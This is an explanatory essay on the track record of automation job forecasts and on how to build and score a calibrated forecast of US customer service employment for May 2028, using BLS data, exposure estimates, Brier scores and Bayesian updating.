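The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes evaluations of its old projections, which few other forecasters do. Veneri (1997) found that the bureau's projections for 1995 had the right direction for all nine major occupational groups but were too conservative, underestimating employment in six. The projections for 2008 to 2018, made in the middle of a recession, did much worse. They correctly identified which occupations would grow faster than the economy 52% of the time, about as often as chance would.

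Results look better on the easier question of whether a group would grow or shrink. The bureau was right for 77% of groups in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012 to 2022, and for 86% in the evaluation for 2014 to 2024, which matches 19 of the 22 major groups. But only four groups shrank in the second period, so guessing that every group would grow would have been right for 18.

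The evaluation for 2014 to 2024 also includes a stricter test, which compares the projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its old share of employment. It adds up the differences between the projected and actual shares across occupations. The projections did better than the naive forecast by 17% for major groups and 7% for detailed occupations, and were closer in 475 of 820 detailed occupations. Expert judgement about technology, industries and demand was therefore only slightly better than assuming that the mix of jobs wouldn't change. Average growth was 12.9%, nearly double the 6.5% the bureau expected.

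Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds the same pattern over a longer record. The bureau's projections usually get the direction right but have understated how much the mix of jobs changes by a factor of two to three. This matters for generative AI because the official projections are usually cited to counter alarming forecasts, and they are better evidence about which occupations will shrink than about how fast.

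### The kinds of error

Only Simon's error was about what machines would be able to do. The other errors concern what happens once a machine can do a task, and each of them has recurred in forecasts about generative AI.

| Error | Earlier case | Generative AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Task taken for job | Hinton went from reading scans to training radiologists | News reports turned Goldman's 300 million exposed jobs into replaced jobs |
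| No date | Frey and Osborne allowed an "unspecified number of years" | Altman called customer support jobs "totally gone" |
| Demand ignored | The 1973 forecast left out new bank branches | Commonwealth Bank counted the calls its bot took, but not the growing total |
| Adoption assumed fast | Cash machines arrived in the 1970s but spread quickly only from the mid-1990s | A news report started Goldman's ten years at once, not when half of firms had adopted AI |
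| New work ignored | Tellers moved from counting cash to selling | Exposure scores leave out the work of instructing and checking AI |
| Slow decline mistaken for none | Official projections had teller jobs growing as online banking spread | Customer service jobs fell almost as much in one year as the official projection for ten |

A forecast that assumes fast adoption may just be early, as the 1973 one partly was. But a forecast that ignores demand or new work can be permanently wrong, because the lost jobs may never outnumber the new ones.

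New work created by automation can also decline later. In Bessen's example, automated phone systems meant fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists to deal with people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists receptionists in *Occupations with the largest job declines*, projecting a loss of 16,000 jobs by 2035.

### Are the famous failures typical?

A list of famous failed forecasts can't show how often such forecasts fail, because people mostly remember the bold ones that turned out badly. Cautious forecasts get less attention. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article published a year before Simon's prediction, stressed the "colossal job that remains to be done" before machines could match living intelligence, but it is rarely quoted. Bold forecasts that came true are also forgotten. Only 40,400 word processors and typists are left in the United States,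 in an occupation that once employed hundreds of thousands, but people rarely cite this decline as a forecasting success.

A fair test needs a complete set of forecasts recorded before the results were known. For capability forecasts, the review by Open Philanthropy comes closest. It found that some of the earliest published predictions do support the impression of widespread over-optimism, so Simon was not an outlier. But that finding is about the field's first years, and Hinton's later ten-year limit for AI reading scans was about right.

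There are two complete sets of job forecasts, and neither resembles the famous failures. The Oxford scores cover 702 occupations and were weakly right about which would do worse. The official projections cover the whole economy and erred mostly by expecting too little change. The objection is therefore partly correct, because automation forecasts have been less consistently exaggerated than the usual cautionary tales suggest. But the official projections come from cautious government economists, and their record doesn't show how often a chief executive's warning of mass unemployment comes true. Nobody seems to have collected those warnings systematically.

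### Whether generative AI belongs with these cases

A reference class is the set of similar past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is. Cash machines and radiology software are a sensible reference class for predicting the effect of generative AI only if generative AI resembles them.

There is a good case that the errors in earlier automation forecasts don't carry over to generative AI, because earlier machines automated a narrow set of tasks and left people the rest. Broady and colleagues conclude that AI has weakened all three of the bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne expected to protect workers. They cite an experiment in which people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as human ones, and another in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people. Frey and Osborne gave writers and editors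 about a 4% and 6% chance of automation, among the lowest of any occupation, but both are now among the occupations where people can use AI most.

This also undermines part of Bessen's argument. He expected people to keep work that needs reassurance and a bedside manner, and noted that computer scientists didn't foresee machines acquiring these abilities soon. If AI can learn the new tasks as fast as people can, displaced workers have nowhere obvious to go, which was not true of tellers. Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to research cited by Chicago Booth Review.

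But most of this evidence is about capability, where the old cases were already a poor guide. A high score on an emotional intelligence test doesn't show that a chatbot can calm an angry customer, and one study that Broady and colleagues cite found ChatGPT's medical answers more neutral and less hopeful than people's. The fast spread of chatbots shows that people are trying them, but firms still have to reorganise, customers still decide how much to buy, and courts still require a lawyer's signature. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in the occupations where Microsoft's Copilot was most useful and fell by 1% where it was least useful. This is only mild support, because the comparison begins before the pandemic and ends before AI agents came into wide use.

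It is probably best to judge different steps of a displacement forecast against different past evidence. The failure of past AI predictions to come true on time is weak evidence about what models will be able to do by 2030, because models have improved so fast. For the later steps, the best evidence is still how slowly firms have changed and how customers have responded to lower prices, until there are signs that employers are giving the new tasks to AI as well.

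Earlier cases of automation are also less reassuring than people who cite them tend to assume. Power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet Bessen notes that the number of factory weaving jobs increased. That required factory output to grow more than fifty-fold, and some of the new cloth replaced what families had woven at home. Demand for calls with insurers seems very unlikely to grow that much.

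Vanguard's chief economist thinks AI is still in its cash machine phase, which would put the larger job losses ahead. In banking, around thirty-five years passed between the cash machine, which did one task, and the phone, which replaced the visit to the branch. Chatbots that answer a question and agents that carry out a whole assignment arrived within about three years of each other, so if the comparison with tellers is right, the period before the larger losses could be much shorter this time.

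## How to calibrate a forecast of AI's effect on jobs

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Most of the predictions about customer support, law and consulting didn't include probabilities, so we can't judge them this way. The steps for making a better forecast are easiest to follow in an example, the number of customer service representatives in the United States in May 2028.

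### Fixing what to count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 2,595,750 customer service representatives in its annual employer survey for May 2025. The forecast is for the survey's count of the same occupation in May 2028. BLS published the May 2025 results on 15 May 2026, after a government shutdown had slowed the work, so the May 2028 results should appear in the spring of 2029.

Using one source for both the starting count and the final count matters because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has two counts. Its *Customer Service Representatives* gives 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, about 70,000 more than its survey, because BLS projections include self-employed people. Someone who started from the survey and resolved the forecast on the projections would mistake that difference for job growth, and it is larger than the whole fall that BLS projects for the first three years.

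The definition of an occupation can also distort a forecast. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines customer service representatives as people who give basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries, and excludes those whose main duty is sales or repair. If an insurer gave its remaining agents sales targets and a new title, the count could fall without anyone leaving. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of public forecasts on a site that scores its forecasters, handles official reclassifications by resolving its questions on the 2025 categories, even if BLS later changes them.

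The survey pools three years of answers, which also affects how uncertain the forecast should be. If BLS keeps the pattern of rounds listed in its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the May 2028 figure will use six half-yearly rounds starting in November 2025, three of which had already gone out to employers by December 2026. Cuts that firms make in early 2028 will hardly show in it.

### Starting from the trend

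Extending a trend gives a first estimate, but the result depends heavily on which years the forecaster extends. Nicastro, in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*, reports that the research firm Forrester expects 49% of current customer service jobs to disappear by 2030, a far more drastic forecast than any of the trends give.

| Pace extended from May 2025 | Change per year | Jobs in May 2028 |
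|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT | −0.4% | 2.56 million |
| BLS projection for 2025 to 2035 | −0.5% | 2.55 million |
| Average of 2022 to 2025 | −3.4% | 2.34 million |
| The year to May 2025 | −4.8% | 2.24 million |
| Forrester's 49%, spread evenly to May 2030 | −12.6% | 1.73 million |

One of the forecasters quoted by Metaculus notes that employment of photographic process workers halved between 2010 and 2015, a fall of about 13% a year, after digital cameras had made most of their work unnecessary. For Forrester's forecast to be right, support jobs would have to disappear about that fast, starting in 2025. That could happen, but it isn't a sensible central estimate for an occupation that was losing 5% a year. Forrester may also be counting jobs lost before subtracting new ones.

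The decline in support jobs that BLS projects looks too mild. BLS expects self-service systems, social media and mobile apps to keep taking over simple tasks, especially in retail, but only gradually. The survey's figures are unlikely to return to that pace quickly because each one pools several rounds. The May 2026 figure drops the rounds from November 2022 and May 2023, when employers had more support staff, so it would probably show a fall even if nobody had cut a job since May 2025. A forecaster should therefore start near the three-year average, at about 2.34 million.

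This forecast predicts the job count but doesn't isolate AI's effect on it. To forecast displacement, the forecaster must also estimate, before the results arrive, what the count would be without AI. If employment had continued at its pace before ChatGPT, the count would be 2.56 million. If the survey then shows 2.34 million, the gap is about 220,000 jobs, but some of those will have gone abroad or been left over from the hiring boom.

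### Putting ranges into the employment formula

The employment formula is a check on the trend because it is based on what AI does rather than on past employment. Each input should be a range that the forecaster is 80% confident contains the true value. The ranges here are illustrative.

| Change from May 2025 to May 2028 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of support work exposed to AI | 40% | 80% |
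| Extra share of the exposed work done with AI | 10% | 50% |
| Time saved on that work | 20% | 60% |
| Output of American support staff | −6% | +6% |

Output could fall even if customers ask as many questions as before, because companies can move the work abroad.

Multiplying the three lowest values for exposure, adoption and time saved gives a labour saving of 0.8%, and multiplying the three highest gives 24%. That range is much too wide, because if each input independently has a one in ten chance of being below its low value, the chance that all three are is one in a thousand. Combining the inputs as probability distributions, with middle values of about 57%, 22% and 35%, gives an 80% range of roughly 1.6% to 12% and a middle estimate of 4.4%. This assumes each input is as likely to be double its middle value as half of it, and likewise for other multiples. Adding the uncertainty about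 output gives a change in employment of between −14% and +2%, with a middle estimate of about −5%, or 2.46 million fewer jobs.

The true range is probably somewhat wider, because the inputs are not independent. When AI improves, it saves more time and more firms use it.

The formula gives 2.46 million, compared with 2.34 million from the trend. The trend already reflects the end of the hiring boom and the lag in the survey, which the formula leaves out. The trend deserves more weight over three years, but the formula would deserve more over ten.

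### Comparing with firms and other forecasters

Firms' own plans look much milder, with executives in four countries expecting AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years. That figure covers all jobs, though, and 0.7% of the 155 million in the American survey is about 1.1 million. If support jobs fell from 2.60 million to 2.34 million entirely because of AI, the decline would account for about a quarter of that loss. This is a large share for an occupation with under 2% of all jobs, but not absurd for the one where the evidence of displacement is strongest. A forecast of 1.73 million would imply a decline equal to four-fifths of the total loss the executives expected, so either the executives or Forrester would have to be badly wrong.

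Crowd forecasts are useful for judging how wide a range should be. Metaculus has a question on people who sell services, an office occupation, but none on customer service representatives. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast was that employment in services sales would fall 2.3% between 2025 and 2030, and the middle half of the forecasters' combined distribution ran from −15% to +7%. For software developers, the median was −6.7% and the middle half ran from −22% to +5%. The ranges for 2027 are much narrower, about 9 percentage points wide for both occupations.

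To try to isolate AI's contribution, the site also asks forecasters what employment would be if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. Their median forecast for all American jobs in 2035 is a 2.2% decline without that condition and a 0.7% rise with it, so they attribute a loss of about 3% of jobs to further progress in AI. That is far less than the unemployment Amodei warned of, though one of the site's professional forecasters expects mass unemployment by 2035.

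AI can now provide a second opinion on a forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of Metaculus's professionals were only slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters that summer, and the gap was not statistically significant. The number of support jobs in 2028 is an ordinary question, but estimating what that number would have been without AI requires a conditional forecast, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges.

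### Stating a probability and scoring it

Taking all this together, an illustrative forecast for May 2028 might be:

- 30% for fewer than 2.24 million jobs, which means a fall faster than last year's
- 40% for 2.24 to 2.40 million
- 20% for 2.40 to 2.55 million
- 10% for more than 2.55 million, which means the BLS projection or better

The middle half of this forecast runs from about 2.22 million to 2.44 million, a spread of 8 points. That is narrower than the Metaculus ranges, and is justified only because the survey is slow and half its rounds have already begun. A reader who finds this argument less convincing should move some probability to both ends.

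The simplest way to score the forecast is to use the 70% probability it gives that the count will be below 2.40 million. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the count is below 2.40 million and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. The forecast would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the count is below 2.40 million, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it isn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

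Forecasters get the best average Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an outcome has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 95%. The 95% forecast will score better seven times out of ten, at 0.0025 against 0.09, but worse the other three times, at 0.90 against 0.49. On average it scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.21 for the 70% forecast and slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

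A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. Forecasting twenty occupations for the same year adds little evidence, because a recession or a leap in AI would push most of them in the same direction. The twenty results would be closer to one or two independent tests. Forecasting every year and comparing the scores with those of a simple rule, such as extending the last three years' trend, is a better test.

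### Revising after one new figure

The forecast can next be tested in spring 2027, when BLS should publish the count for May 2026. To use that count properly, the forecaster has to estimate beforehand how likely each result would be in each of the four cases. For example, a first-year fall of over 4% might have a 70% chance if the 2028 count is going to be below 2.24 million, but only a 5% chance if it is going to stay above 2.55 million. Once the count is published, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each case's starting probability by the likelihood of the published result in that case, then rescaling the products to add up to 100%.

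| Jobs in May 2028 | Probability now | Chance of a first-year fall under 2% | Revised after that fall | Chance of a first-year fall over 4% | Revised after that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.24 million | 30% | 5% | 7% | 70% | 55% |
| 2.24 to 2.40 million | 40% | 10% | 17% | 35% | 36% |
| 2.40 to 2.55 million | 20% | 45% | 39% | 15% | 8% |
| Above 2.55 million | 10% | 85% | 37% | 5% | 1% |

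After a fall of less than 2%, the probability of a count below 2.40 million drops from 70% to 24%. A fall between 2% and 4% would raise it only slightly, to about 77%, and a larger fall would raise it to 91%. One year's figure can change the forecast this much because a year is a third of the forecast period and the pooling makes each year's figure a good predictor of the next. If a forecaster would still say 70% after a fall of 1%, the original forecast wasn't really based on the trend.

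### Fast models and slow firms

AI is improving much faster than employment data can change, and a forecast has to allow for both speeds. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it will double ten times between May 2025 and May 2028, an increase of about a thousandfold.

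The exact rate is less certain than the direction. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which would give about a 330-fold increase over the same three years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

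A thousandfold increase in METR's time horizon doesn't mean anything like a thousandfold effect on support jobs. A typical support contact takes minutes, and AI passed that length long ago. Reliability matters more than task length, because a company can't let a bot handle refunds if it gets half of them wrong. METR's headline measure uses a 50% success rate. Some support work also depends on judgement, where progress is slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

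Adoption also limits how much labour AI can save. In the middle case of the formula, 57% of support work is exposed and firms start using AI for another 22% of that exposed work. Even if AI did this additional work instantly, it could save at most 13% of the labour. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the eleven months when the Census question stayed the same. At that rate the share doubles about every 22 months, which is six times as long as METR's doubling time.

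A forecast can reasonably account for fast AI progress by raising the inputs that depend on the models and basing adoption on firms' own record. Raising the time saved from 35% to 60% lifts the middle labour saving from 4.4% to 7.6%. Doubling the extra adoption as well lifts it to about 15%, so the forecast changes most if better models also speed up adoption. That could happen if AI agents can do the integration work that has held firms back, or if new companies built around AI take customers from old ones. Metaculus quotes a forecaster who expects the shift to new companies to take several years.

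The extreme cases deserve some probability too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecast based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If they are right, the trend in support jobs will be a poor guide to 2030, but still a fair guide to a May 2028 figure that includes staffing patterns from late 2025.

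### What should move the forecast

The most useful evidence between annual figures is whether employers replace people who leave. BLS expects about 290,000 openings for customer service representatives a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. Slightly more people, about 300,000, would leave each year, because BLS expects some posts to disappear. Employment would fall 4.8% a year if employers left about four in ten of those 300,000 posts empty, even with no layoffs. So a forecaster should watch job advertisements for support staff and compare them with those for other office jobs, since high interest rates would reduce both.

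| Observation | Effect on the forecast number of support jobs |
|---|---|
| Support advertisements fall while other office advertisements hold up | Lower |
| AI resolves a problem for well under the cost of an offshore agent | Lower |
| Ordinary insurers and retailers, not only enthusiasts, end most contacts without a person | Lower, if the number of contacts is steady |
| Customers make many more contacts because answers are quick | Higher |
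| Companies that automated support start rebuilding their human teams | Higher |
| A recession begins | Lower, but the counterfactual falls too |
| A model sets a record on a benchmark | Almost none |

The last row follows from the forecast's assumption that models will keep improving fast. Only a result that is surprising given that assumption should change the forecast. A sudden stop in progress would be surprising, so it should raise the number.

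### How forecasters have revised

AI company leaders' forecasts are a useful guide to what the models will do, with a modest delay added, but that record doesn't carry over to jobs. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI's abilities and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only a little. What they expected in six months generally took between six and eighteen. In May 2026, Altman admitted that he had been wrong about entry-level office jobs. He had been nearly right about the technology but wrong about the timing of its effect on jobs. He gave no number before or after the admission, so nobody can tell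 how much his view changed.

Amodei has repeated his warning on Fox News, according to Farsight, a magazine about the future. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that people should ignore AI researchers on this subject, himself included, and "listen to economists who have spent their career studying this". According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Amodei and several other forecasters moved their expected dates for human-level AI later during 2025. A later date should lower the chance of 10% to 20% unemployment by 2030, unless he thinks weaker AI would be enough to cause it. He put no probability on the warning, so nobody can check whether he adjusted it. Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who updated between January and April 2026 then moved to an earlier date.

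*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people, including all customer service agents and paralegals, at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. This suggests that studying adoption and customer demand would improve a jobs forecast more than studying the next model.

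Those forecasts may still be too mild, because the respondents underestimated how fast AI was improving. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, METR was measuring horizons of up to 27 hours on software tasks, so that part of the scenario had roughly come true four years early.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast has the same problem. The institute asked when a commercial AI system would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The experts' middle range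 was 2039 to 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecast implies about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The panel also forecast that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, but if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from three hours to eight in about five months. The 2047 and 2050 medians are therefore probably too late. They are also the wrong dates for forecasting support jobs, because a company can stop hiring replacements for call-centre staff who leave before AI outperforms the best lawyers and engineers.

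### Allowing for incentives

Companies that sell AI gain from exaggerating its effect on jobs, and employers who need their staff's cooperation gain from playing it down. Research firms also gain from predicting larger losses, because a forecast of 49% gets more attention than one of 9%. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* says the firm is asked every day what staffing will look like in two or five years.

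AI companies can also have reason to understate AI's effect on jobs, since a company facing new regulation or a hostile public would rather talk about helping workers than replacing them. Official forecasters are likely to suffer more for a false alarm than for being a little slow, which may be one reason their projections have tended to show too little change. Public scoring reduces these pressures, but less so for distant questions, since a Metaculus forecaster won't learn their score on 2035 employment until at least 2035.

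Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to allow for a person's incentives by estimating how likely that person would be to make a statement if it were false. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that the number of support jobs will fall below 2.40 million at 70%, and a seller of support software then announces that these jobs are disappearing. If the seller would say this 90% of the time when the count was heading below 2.40 million and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise the forecast to only about 72%. Suppose instead that the seller admits its customers are keeping nearly all their agents. If it would admit this 5% of the time when the count was heading below 2.40 million and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the forecast should fall from 70% to 28%. These likelihoods are guesses, but the ratio between the two in each pair matters more than their exact values.

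Altman's admission falls somewhere between the two. It went against a prediction that had helped make his technology look powerful, but it was a reassuring thing for the head of an AI company to say when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so it deserves less weight than a plain confession would.
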